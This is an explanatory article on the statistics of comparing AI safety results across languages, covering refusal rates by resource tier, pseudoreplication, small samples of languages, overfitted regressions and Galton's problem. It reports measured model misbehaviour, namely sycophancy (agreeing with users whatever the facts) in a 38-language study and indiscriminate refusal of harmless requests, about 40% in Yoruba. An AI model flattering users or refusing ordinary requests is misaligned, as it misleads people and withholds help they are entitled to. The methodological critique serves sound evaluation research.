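# Statistical pitfalls in comparing AI safety behavior across languages

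## Safety scores by language and how languages are grouped

Multilingual safety evaluation tests whether an AI language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, handles harmful requests equally well in different languages. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with things like building a bomb or committing fraud. Most of that training, and most of the text the models learn from before it, is in English and a few other widely written languages. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly reported that models refuse harmful requests less consistently in other languages.

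Researchers have also tried to explain why safety scores differ across languages. They usually compare the scores, find that languages with little text online do worse, and conclude that the lack of text is the cause. It is hard to tell whether such a comparison supports that conclusion, because languages share ancestors, alphabets and vocabulary, and a typical test covers only ten or twenty of them.

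### From a list of requests to a score

A test usually begins with a list of harmful requests in English. The researchers translate the list into every language under test. The versions of a request in different languages are called parallel prompts. The researchers give the model each prompt and have a grader label the answers. The grader can be a person, but with thousands of answers it is usually another language model following written instructions. The score for a language is the share of answers in that language with a given label.

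Parallel prompts give every language an equally harmful set of requests, but a translated English list will miss harms that only make sense locally. Translators and graders also make mistakes more often in some languages than in others.

The most important score here is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. If a model declines 512 of 572 harmful requests in English, its English refusal rate is 89.5%. A model that declined everything would score 100% but be useless, so a careful test also includes innocent requests (a recipe, a summary of an article) and measures harmless refusal, the share of those that the model declines. A low refusal rate doesn't show how much harm the answers would do, because a model that barely speaks a language may answer harmful requests with nonsense.

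### Ways of grouping languages

A language's resource level is the amount of text in it that is available for training. People outside the company that trained a model rarely know how much of the training data was in a particular language, such as Amharic, so researchers use a proxy, often the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many then group languages into resource tiers. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. German is high-resource by this definition, Greek is medium-resource and Khmer is low-resource.

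The cut-offs between tiers are conventions. A language at 0.9% has more in common with one at 1.1% than with one at 0.11%, but the tiers group it with the one at 0.11%. The proxy is also the same for every model, regardless of its training data. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, may well have trained them on a far higher share of Chinese than the web average.

Languages can also be grouped by family or by script. A language family is a group of languages that linguists have shown to descend from one ancestor. English, Russian, Persian and Hindi are Indo-European, while Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic are Afro-Asiatic. A script is a writing system, and grouping languages by script gives different groups than grouping them by family. Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic use three different scripts, while Swahili and English both use the Latin alphabet despite having no known common ancestor.

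Language contact, in which languages influence each other because their speakers interact, is one reason for the mismatch. Persian is an Indo-European language, but it took its script and much of its vocabulary from Arabic. Finally, typology classifies languages by structure and ignores descent. Linguists have not shown Japanese and Korean to be related, but a typologist would place them close together because both put the verb at the end of the sentence and mark a noun's role with a particle that follows the noun.

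### The usual finding and the claims people draw from it

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) give the broadest statement of the usual finding in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They followed PRISMA 2020, a standard protocol for systematic reviews, and narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies. Across these studies, they found that models were persistently less safe in languages with fewer resources.

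The direction of the gap seems well supported, but its size is less certain because the review summarizes the studies in words and does not pool them into one estimate. The 50 studies are also not fully independent evidence, since some draw on the same prompts. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in Somali, describes AdvBench, an English list of harmful instructions, as widely used, and Aziz and colleagues also draw on it. Researchers who found no gap may also have been less likely to publish.

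People draw several claims from this pattern, and each needs different evidence. The most modest is that a particular model is worse in particular languages. *SomaliBench Eval* tests how far refusals carry over from English to Somali in open-weight models, which anyone can download. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages and reports low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of them, with higher rates when the same models answered English translations of the prompts. A different automatic grader gave higher refusal rates for the African languages, so some of the gap may come from how refusals were measured. Good measurement is enough to support this kind of claim. Someone about to offer a chatbot in Mogadishu can act on a low Somali refusal rate without knowing why it is low.

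A stronger claim is that a shortage of text causes the gap. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, most studies trace the problem to pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from raw text. They cite *The Language Barrier* (Shen and colleagues, 2024), which found that later safety training mainly helped in languages already well represented in pre-training. If the claim is right, adding Somali text to the pre-training data should raise the Somali refusal rate.

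The same review also attributes less reliable refusals to features of the language itself, namely rich morphology (the building of long words out of many meaningful parts) and underrepresented scripts. It proposes that the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before the model reads it, tends to break words in these languages into fragments, so the model grasps their meaning less well and refuses less reliably. If so, more training text might not be enough, and a developer should consider a better tokenizer.

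It matters which explanation is true because the answer determines what to spend money on. But the evidence for both often comes from the same kind of table, with one row per language, and the languages with little text often also have an unusual script or an unfamiliar grammar.

### A worked example with 23 languages

The study by Aziz and colleagues is a useful example because it reports a rate for every language and model. It uses PolyRefuse, an existing set of prompts. The harmful prompts come from three English collections, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. PolyRefuse covered English and 13 other languages, and the three researchers added nine more with Google Translate, which its makers had also used. Each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

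They gave these to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba, Gemma-2-9B-it from Google and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to classify each answer as a refusal or not. The average refusal rates by tier were as follows.

| Tier | Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Medium | 7 | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
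| Low | 6 | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

Recomputing the averages from the per-language rates reproduces every figure here. For example, the medium-tier average is (74.4 + 92.5 + 69.8) / 3 = 78.9.

Refusal falls by 9 points from the high to the medium tier and by 35 points from the medium to the low tier. The size of the decline also varies considerably by model. Gemma's refusal falls by only 2 points between the top two tiers, and its average in the low tier is slightly better than Llama's in the medium tier.

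Tier averages hide differences between languages, so here are the individual rates for Qwen2.5-7B, from highest to lowest within each tier. The language families are those Aziz and colleagues list, and the scripts are the usual ones for each language.

| Tier | Language | Family | Script | Refusal rate (%) | Harmless refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | English | Indo-European | Latin | 89.5 | 0.4 |
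| High | Polish | Indo-European | Latin | 87.6 | 0.8 |
| High | German | Indo-European | Latin | 87.2 | 1.0 |
| High | Italian | Indo-European | Latin | 87.2 | 1.2 |
| High | Russian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | 86.4 | 0.8 |
| High | Spanish | Indo-European | Latin | 85.7 | 1.2 |
| High | Dutch | Indo-European | Latin | 85.3 | 1.0 |
| High | French | Indo-European | Latin | 85.1 | 1.0 |
| High | Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | Chinese characters | 81.3 | 0.4 |
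| High | Japanese | Japonic | Chinese characters and kana | 80.8 | 0.8 |
| Medium | Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | Arabic | 82.5 | 1.0 |
| Medium | Thai | Kra-Dai | Thai | 81.5 | 1.2 |
| Medium | Korean | Koreanic | Hangul | 77.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | Greek | Indo-European | Greek | 76.6 | 5.2 |
| Medium | Hebrew | Afro-Asiatic | Hebrew | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Medium | Persian | Indo-European | Arabic | 67.0 | 2.0 |
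| Medium | Hindi | Indo-European | Devanagari | 66.3 | 3.4 |
| Low | Yoruba | Niger-Congo | Latin | 43.5 | 39.8 |
| Low | Sinhala | Indo-European | Sinhala | 41.4 | 11.6 |
| Low | Khmer | Austroasiatic | Khmer | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| Low | Burmese | Sino-Tibetan | Burmese | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| Low | Swahili | Niger-Congo | Latin | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Low | Amharic | Afro-Asiatic | Ethiopic | 4.4 | 5.4 |

Yoruba has the highest refusal rate in the low tier, but the last column shows that Qwen also declines about 40% of harmless requests in Yoruba, so most of that apparent safety is indiscriminate refusal. Aziz and colleagues subtract the harmless refusal rate from the refusal rate to get a measure they call refusal selectivity. On this measure, Yoruba drops from first to fifth of the six languages, at 3.7 points. Amharic scores minus 1.0, meaning that the model declines harmless requests slightly more often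 than harmful ones, so its refusals in Amharic carry almost no information about harm.

The order of the languages also varies across models. Swahili is Qwen's second-worst language but Gemma's best in the low tier, at 86.2%. Llama refuses only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, which is a lower rate than in any medium-tier language except Korean. The amount of text on the web probably doesn't fully explain this, since Japanese has the same share of Common Crawl whichever model you test.

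Aziz and colleagues mainly study what happens inside the models, where harmful and harmless prompts remain distinguishable even in languages in which the model seldom refuses. This counts against the simplest scarcity explanation, that a model trained on too little text in a language cannot detect harmful requests in it. They say that their check of the translations cannot settle whether resource tier causes the refusal gap. They also compare how well safety classifiers carry over between languages, but say that six low-resource languages are too few for a typological conclusion.

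### What is known about current models

The study used small versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all three model families date from 2024. There is little published evidence on whether the strongest models of late 2026 still behave this way, mostly because published results are not broken down by language.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint government test in ten languages, with both human and automatic graders. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and the gap depended on the type of harm. Protection against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) was weakest, and protection of intellectual property was strongest. The human's label counted when the two graders disagreed, which makes the scores more reassuring than those from a model alone. But the test covered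 only Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and the second is just a larger model from the same family as the Gemma above.

*HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, tests newer models and includes low-resource languages. It put 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages to four commercial models and counted explicit refusals. Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, or about two out of 3,600. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, which works out to about 16 refusals, 14 of them in Swahili and Zulu. A medical assistant ought to answer these questions, so the benchmark measures refusals of harmless requests. The results suggest that the problem seen with Yoruba has largely gone away in newer models, at least for medicine, but they don't show whether those models decline harmful requests in Swahili.

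Scores for harmful requests have to come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a new model. The sections on unsafe requests and jailbreaks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divide results by kind of harm, not by language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but gives a single rate for all seven together. That rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the answer did not facilitate the harm, so it differs from a refusal rate in that a useless answer also counts as safe. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% when reached directly, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), and 99.53% on the claude.ai website.

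A pooled rate can hide a large gap between languages. If each of the seven languages had the same number of prompts, a pooled rate of 94.67% could mean six languages at 100% and a seventh at about 63%. A gap that large is unlikely, but the pooled rate doesn't rule it out. The 99.53% rate is much more informative, because under the same assumption no language could be below about 96.7%. *Section 8*, a third-party web summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions minimal differences across the same seven languages, which suggests that the real spread is small.

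On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests, a figure that again pools languages. Some tests cover only English, such as a harder set of harmless requests that Anthropic ran on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model refused these less often than the requests in the easier multilingual set, and Anthropic thought this was probably partly because the harder set was only in English.

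A bigger limitation is the choice of languages. By the Common Crawl tiers, four of Anthropic's seven languages are high-resource, three are medium-resource, and none is low-resource. The 23-language study includes all seven. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate in that study averages 81.2% over those seven languages, so testing only them would have missed its 28.8% average in the low-resource tier.

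## How many observations a multilingual test contains

The 23-language study collected 13,156 answers to harmful prompts from each model, 572 in each language. Those 572 answers are plenty for measuring how often Qwen refuses in Amharic. The study provides much less evidence for a claim about low-resource languages in general, because only six of the 23 languages were low-resource.

### Prompts and languages as units

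A unit of analysis is whatever a study samples, and the right unit depends on the claim. If the claim is that Qwen refuses less often in Amharic than in English, the unit is the prompt, because the two languages are fixed but another researcher would have picked other prompts. With 572 prompts, the margin of error is under three points for each language, and the gap between the languages is 85 points.

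Now suppose the claim is that Qwen refuses less often in low-resource languages. Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba then stand in for thousands of languages that nobody tested. The languages are now a sample too, and a sample of six. Doubling the number of prompts would give a sharper picture of those six and no information about a seventh. (A claim about language models in general has yet another sample to worry about, the models, and there were three.)

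Counting every answer as separate evidence about languages is a statistical error called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes the term from Hurlbert, who used it for pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from separate units.

### The error in a tier average

The variance of a tier's average score has two parts:

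variance = (between-language variance ÷ number of languages) + (prompt variance ÷ total number of prompts)

The between-language variance is the squared standard deviation of the languages' true rates around the tier's average. The prompt variance is the variance of single answers within a language. If answers score either 0 or 100, their standard deviation is at most 50 points, reached when the rate is 50%. The square root of the whole sum is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the tested average and the average over all languages of that kind.

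If a test uses 4,950 prompts in each of five languages, and the languages differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the language part is 100 / 5 = 20 and the prompt part is 2,500 / 24,750, or about 0.1. The standard error is √20.1, or about 4.5 points. With the prompt part alone, it would be about 0.3 points. Adding five more languages would cut the standard error to 3.2 points, while using ten times as many prompts would barely change it.

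An analyst who treated the 24,750 answers as independent would report a margin of error of ±0.6 points. The correct margin is about ±12 points. It is wider than the usual two standard errors because the analyst has to estimate the spread between languages from only five languages.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here n is the number of answers per language and ρ is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between languages. In the example ρ is about 100 / 2,500 = 0.04, so the design effect is about 199. The 24,750 answers therefore give about as much information as 124 answers, each from a different, randomly chosen language. *evalci* (2026), a software library for putting error bars on evaluations, cites work by Miller showing that standard errors can more than triple once the analysis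 accounts for repeated answers to the same question. In this example, where the clusters are languages, standard errors grow by a factor of 14.

Parallel prompts reuse the same sample in every language. If the English list is unusually easy to refuse, every translation of it probably is too, and adding languages doesn't average that out. In this example, this could add at most 0.7 points of error, and much of that cancels out when comparing two tiers that get the same prompts.

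A spread of ten points between languages is realistic. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, gave four models a question-answering test in 12 languages. The standard deviation of scores between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, it was only 0.7 to 1.5 points on average across repeated runs and resampled questions.

The same three researchers also examined how this affects comparisons between models, using a test of recognizing names in text with 61 datasets in 51 languages. They compared six trained models in pairs. With all 61 datasets held fixed, 13 of the 15 differences exceeded two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for statistical significance. When they drew ten datasets at random each time, to imitate a smaller test, only eight did.

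For the safety data, you can calculate the standard error of an average refusal rate from the table of Qwen's rates by dividing the standard deviation of the languages' rates by the square root of the number of languages. The observed rates already contain both parts of the variance, so you don't have to separate them. The six low-resource rates have a standard deviation of 14.2 points, so the standard error of their average is 5.8. The 95% interval runs from about 14% to 44%, whereas an analysis of individual answers would have given 27% to 30%. But the gap between the high and low tiers is 57 points, with an interval of about 42 to 72, which is large enough to detect with a small sample of languages.

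Smaller gaps take more languages to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two tiers, when the languages' scores within each tier have a standard deviation of 10 points, a researcher needs about 17 languages per tier. Most multilingual safety tests include fewer than 17 languages in total.

With few languages, it is also hard to estimate how much languages vary. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), which covered only eight languages, lists this among its limitations. If eight languages show a standard deviation of 10 points, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 20. Standard corrections for clustered data also become unreliable. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and puts the real false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when there are 11 to 20 clusters. Its clusters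 are models, but the same arithmetic applies to languages.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". By "language" he meant the words in an experiment, not languages like Hausa and Thai, but his reasoning applies directly to multilingual tests.

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain the problem with a thought experiment that Clark borrowed from Coleman. One experimenter believes that people do better at some task, such as spelling, with nouns than with verbs. A second believes the opposite. There is actually no difference. Each draws a random set of nouns and verbs and tests people on it. The first happens to draw easy nouns and the second easy verbs, and both get a statistically significant result. Both could also replicate their result with new participants if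 they kept the same words, even though neither has learned anything about nouns and verbs in general.

The experimenters treated the words as a fixed effect, as if any other selection would have given the same result. They should have treated the words as a random effect, a sample from a population whose members vary.

In a multilingual test, high- and low-resource languages take the place of the nouns and verbs, and prompts take the place of the people. Suppose that resource level has no effect, and that languages differ for other reasons with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher draws five languages from each tier and gives each language 4,950 prompts. The two averages will typically differ by around 6 points either way, purely because of which languages were drawn. In a test that counts only the prompts, any difference above 0.9 points will be significant. The researcher will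 therefore find an effect of resource level almost nine times in ten, when this should happen one time in 20.

This case is extreme but plausible. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated the standard tests from psychology experiments, which averaged over either people or words. In the worst cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate. They also found that the tests designed to fix this problem were very conservative when items or people varied little, so those tests could miss real effects.

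Almost 40 years after Clark's warning, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) called the problem pervasive but largely ignored. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* raises the same problem in brain-imaging studies that show people a small set of pictures or words. Most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many accept the same comparison when the five are stimuli. Comparisons that rely on a tier of five languages deserve the same distrust.

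Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 fruits. It was right 48% of the time over 500 trials, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Accuracy was 76% when they moved the question to the end of the prompt, and 30% when they replaced mangoes and peaches with Airedales and aspidistras. The margin of error covered only the choice of list, not these changes to the prompt. Similarly, if a safety score comes from one translation of each request, its margin of error doesn't cover the choice of translation.

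Treating languages as fixed is sometimes correct. A company that offers its product in seven languages and tests all seven has no untested languages to generalize to, so its average over those languages has only prompt error. *GYROval* cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that whether to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the units and how treatment was assigned. Similarity among answers within a cluster is not enough to decide.

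The second half of that result matters for causal claims. If the company says that a shortage of text *caused* the low score in one of its languages, resource level is the treatment, and it is the same for every prompt in a language. Even testing every language on the company's list therefore gives only seven resource levels to compare.

### What a handful of languages can show

Many studies skip the tiers and calculate a correlation between scores and some trait of the language. Suppose the correlation between the rate of unsafe answers and resource level is −0.7 over ten languages. A correlation that strong passes the usual significance test, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.92 to −0.13. The square of a correlation is the share of variance a predictor accounts for, so resource level could account for anywhere from 2% to 85% of the variance between languages. With 40 languages, the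 interval would narrow to about −0.83 to −0.50. With four, a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant.

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) infers a trend from four West African languages, Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, which safety researchers have mostly ignored. The benchmark has 14 harmful requests ("probes") per language, which Faruna wrote in each language instead of translating them from English. Many use a local framing, such as a request from a traditional ruler or a question about folk medicine. Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

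Gemini refused about 90% of the probes in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Faruna notes that Yoruba has the largest online presence of the four African languages and Igala the smallest, and concludes that the order fits an explanation based on training data.

With 14 probes, the nearest possible counts for the four languages are 8, 7, 6 and 5 refusals, so each language differs from the next by one answer. Eight refusals in 14 give a 95% interval of about 33% to 79% for the refusal rate, and five give about 16% to 61%. These are Wilson intervals, which work better in small samples than the textbook formula based on a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that formula below a few hundred data points. If the model were equally likely to refuse in Yoruba and Igala, a difference of three or more refusals would occur about a third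 of the time.

The order of the languages isn't much evidence either. Four languages have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into one predicted order by luck. Faruna describes both Igbo and Hausa as having a moderate online presence, so either order of those two would have fit, which raises the chance to 1 in 12. This calculation also assumes that he wrote down the prediction before seeing the results.

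LSR does support a gap between English and at least some of these languages. The difference between thirteen refusals in English and five in Igala is unlikely to be luck (p is about 0.004, treating the probes as independent). For Yoruba, the same test gives about 0.08, which is suggestive. But language may not be the cause, because the English probes are blunt requests while the others are set in a story or a cultural context. Faruna says that framing doesn't drive the pattern but gives no separate refusal rates for framed English probes, which would be the natural check. In his limitations, he says that a production-grade benchmark would need at least 50 probes per language. That would narrow the intervals, but the trend would still rest on four languages.

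### The 38-language sycophancy study

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) have far more data in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They wrote 150 pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing, for each of 33 topics, from diets to tax evasion, and translated the set into 37 other languages. That makes 4,950 pairs per language, 188,100 per model and 1,128,600 across all six models. They measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts, as the share of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the agreeing answer.

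They classified 19 languages as high-resource, 14 as low-resource and five as "zero-shot", meaning almost absent from the data that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. The five zero-shot languages are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot | Gap, high to low (points) | Gap, high to zero-shot (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
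| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 24.8 | 29.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 0.8 | 13.1 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | −1.0 | 36.4 |

The number of instances, 1.1 million, has little bearing on how far these gaps generalize. Each model has results for 38 languages, and the zero-shot average comes from five languages.

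Shah and colleagues then asked whether traits of the languages predict sycophancy beyond resource tier. They fitted a linear regression to each model's 38 rates, first with tier as the only predictor and then with language family and script added. R², the share of the variance the predictors account for, rose by 0.175 to 0.312. They called this a massive increase in explanatory power and took it as confirmation that structural properties of languages influence sycophancy.

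But R² can't go down when you add predictors, and nearly always goes up, even if they are meaningless. The increase therefore has to be compared with what the same number of meaningless predictors would produce.

### How much R² rises by chance

The regression on tier alone has three parameters, an average for each tier. With 38 languages, that leaves 35 residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent ways in which the rates can still depart from the model's predictions. A predictor with no connection to sycophancy will still line up with some of those departures by accident, and least squares, the fitting method, exploits every accident. On average, one irrelevant predictor absorbs 1/35 of the variance that the smaller model left over. For any number of them:

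expected rise in R² = (1 − R² of the smaller model) × added parameters ÷ its residual degrees of freedom

With 35 irrelevant predictors that don't duplicate each other, the leftover variance would be gone and the fit would be perfect.

The paper's appendix lists the family and script of every language. The 38 languages belong to ten families, with 20 of them Indo-European, and use 18 scripts, 13 of which appear in only one language each. A regression needs one coefficient for every category after the first, so it needs nine for family and 17 for script. Three of these 26 are redundant. For example, the four Dravidian languages each have their own script, so a separate Dravidian coefficient adds nothing. With the remaining 23 parameters added, the expected rise is 23/35, or about 66%, of the leftover variance.

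Shah and colleagues don't say whether they merged the rare scripts into one category. Merging them would leave only 14 added parameters, so the table gives the expected rise with and without merging.

| Model | R², tier only | R², with family and script | Reported rise | Expected by chance, 23 parameters | Expected by chance, 14 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.324 | 0.610 | 0.286 | 0.444 | 0.270 |
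| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.610 | 0.785 | 0.175 | 0.256 | 0.156 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.333 | 0.646 | 0.312 | 0.438 | 0.267 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.672 | 0.875 | 0.204 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.479 | 0.745 | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.208 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.716 | 0.905 | 0.189 | 0.187 | 0.114 |

With a coefficient for every script, random labels would have done better than family and script in five of the six models, and about as well in Sarvam-M. With the rare scripts merged, the reported rises are all somewhat larger than expected by chance, but only those for Mistral and Sarvam-M pass a conventional 5% test. Either way, the evidence that family or script matters is weak. They may still matter, because a regression with 12 or 21 residual degrees of freedom could easily miss a real effect.

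No other language in the study uses the Khmer script, so the regression's Khmer-script coefficient affects only the prediction for Khmer. Least squares sets the coefficient to whatever value makes that prediction exactly right. If someone had mistyped Khmer's sycophancy rate as 5%, the coefficient would change and the prediction would still match the recorded rate exactly. The coefficient is therefore the part of Khmer's score that the other predictors don't explain.

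Shah and colleagues report that isolated scripts, such as those of Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are strong predictors of sycophancy. With one coefficient per script, this means only that these three languages had high sycophancy scores. To separate the effect of the script from that of the language, you would need several languages written in the same script, which are hard to find for Khmer and Lao.

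The full regression fits 22 of the 38 languages with no error. These include the 13 languages with a script to themselves and others such as Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet but is the only Turkic language. The remaining 16 fall into four groups: nine European languages in the Latin alphabet; Hindi, Marathi and Nepali; Persian and Urdu; and Malay and Tagalog. The reported R² is below 1 only because languages within these groups differ from each other.

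The full regression estimates the effect of resource tier from only five languages. Because it holds family and script constant, it needs languages that share both but differ in tier, and the study has only two such groups. Assamese and Bengali are both Indo-European languages written in the Bengali script, but one is zero-shot and the other is low-resource. Indonesian, Malay and Tagalog are all Austronesian languages written in the Latin alphabet, but Indonesian is high-resource and the other two are low-resource.

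Larger studies have this problem too. *DEPART* (2026) covered 54 languages, seven models and about 18 benchmarks. Separate coefficients for the hundreds of possible combinations would still have overfitted, so the study treated the combinations as random effects, which pull poorly supported estimates toward zero.

### Which of the study's conclusions hold up

The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages is large compared with its sampling error. Shah and colleagues don't report how much languages vary within a tier, but the tier averages and the R² of the smaller regression imply a standard deviation of about 5 to 9.5 points, depending on the model. With 19 high-resource languages and five zero-shot ones, the gaps are 3.4 to 9 standard errors wide. Llama's gap is the least certain, at 11 points with an interval of roughly 4 to 18. This calculation treats the languages as unrelated,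 which they aren't. All five zero-shot languages also come from South and Southeast Asia, so a claim about Khmer, Lao and neighboring languages is safer than one about Wolof or Quechua.

The gap in sycophancy between high- and low-resource languages is clear in four models but absent in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. The paper attributes the absence to both models' multilingual training. Its table therefore contradicts the statement that sycophancy is significantly higher in low-resource languages in every model.

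Another conclusion is that models give no extra protection on dangerous topics. The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about the same for safety-critical topics as for neutral ones (in Qwen, 19.8 points against 18.2). The small number of languages matters less here, because the same languages appear on both sides of the comparison and much of the effect of each one's peculiarities cancels out. The comparison is weaker on topics, since only four of the 33 are safety-critical and one of those is mental health treatment. The results also vary more across models than the word "uniform" suggests. In Sarvam-M, the gap is 6 points larger for safety-critical topics than for neutral ones, while in Aya it is almost 4 points smaller.

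This regression doesn't support the claim that language family and script shape sycophancy. The paper also claims to have causal evidence that the tokenizer is responsible, but that evidence consists of correlations over the same 38 languages and a comparison of two models that differ in training data as well as tokenizer.

### Many comparisons

A 5% significance test gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no real difference. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Multilingual studies quickly reach this many tests, since comparing every pair among 23 languages takes 253. If the model were equally safe in every language, about 13 of those tests would still come out significant.

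The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Shah and colleagues applied it to their comparisons between pairs of tiers. If they had merged the rare scripts and tested the rise in R² for each of the six models, neither Mistral's nor Sarvam-M's rise would have stayed significant after the correction.

The correction only works if you know how many tests the researcher ran. A researcher with ten languages and a database of their traits can try resource level, script, word order, tokenizer fertility and half a dozen others before choosing one to write about. The correlation of −0.7 over ten languages is significant if it was the only one tested (p is about 0.02). If it was the strongest of ten, it would have to reach about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Readers usually can't tell whether the researcher tested one trait or ten unless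 the researcher published the plan in advance.

A pattern that appears in all six models could still be a fluke, because all six got the same 38 sets of translated prompts. If the Lao translation happened to make the agreeing answers sound more natural, Lao would probably look sycophantic in every model. Testing six models therefore still gives only 38 observations for comparing languages, each repeated six times.

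## Relatedness between languages

The margins of error so far were calculated as if each language were a separate draw from a pool. But Spanish, Italian and French all descend from Latin, and 12 of the 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues tested are Indo-European. If a model that refuses reliably in Spanish is likely to do so in Italian too, testing Italian after Spanish adds less information than testing Korean would. Anthropologists ran into this problem in the 1880s, when they began to count customs across societies.

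### Galton's objection to Tylor

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, the anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of roughly 350 peoples and looked for customs that occurred together. More than thirty of these peoples named parents after their child, so that a man with a daughter called Mary became "father of Mary". In 22 of them, husbands also lived with the wife's family, where Tylor expected 11 by chance. Fourteen also had a rule that husbands avoid their wife's relatives, where he expected four. He concluded that the customs depended on causes that act on all of humanity.

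Tylor presented these results in 1888 at the Anthropological Institute in London, with the statistician Francis Galton in the audience. Galton objected that two customs can also coincide because peoples borrow from each other or inherit both customs from a common ancestor. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) relates his argument that the customs are then duplicate copies of one original. If each of Tylor's peoples had one sister people with the same inherited customs, he would really have had 11 coincidences where chance gives five or six. The ratio would still be two to one, but it would be much more likely to arise by chance.

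In 1961 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll gave the objection its modern name and form in *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem*. He described the task as distinguishing "functional" associations, in which one trait has something to do with the other, from "historical" ones, in which the two merely spread together. He also allowed for a mixed kind. Two customs could spread together because they work well together, so evidence of shared history doesn't rule out a functional link.

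Linguists who look for correlations between features of languages have the same difficulty. *Phylogenetic Typology* calls it a major obstacle, because common statistical tests assume independent samples, and languages resemble each other because of both shared ancestry and contact.

### Siestas, acacia trees and road deaths

In *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, Roberts and Winters (2013) tested how absurd a correlation between cultural traits could be while still looking rigorous. They found that countries with more linguistic diversity have more road deaths (r = 0.45, p = 0.003), even after controlling for income, population, migration, the length of the road network and several other factors. They also found that cultures that take siestas have languages with simpler verbs (p = 0.001), and that languages that use pitch to distinguish words tend to occur where acacia trees grow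 (p = 0.0002). They joined these correlations with some from earlier studies into a closed chain that runs from linguistic diversity through climate, siestas, extramarital sex and political collectivism to acacia trees, which predict road deaths.

Relatedness explains some of these links. When Roberts and Winters repeated the siesta analysis with a family tree for 127 languages, the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.9. The link between acacias and tone was significant within only one language family, which counts against a causal explanation.

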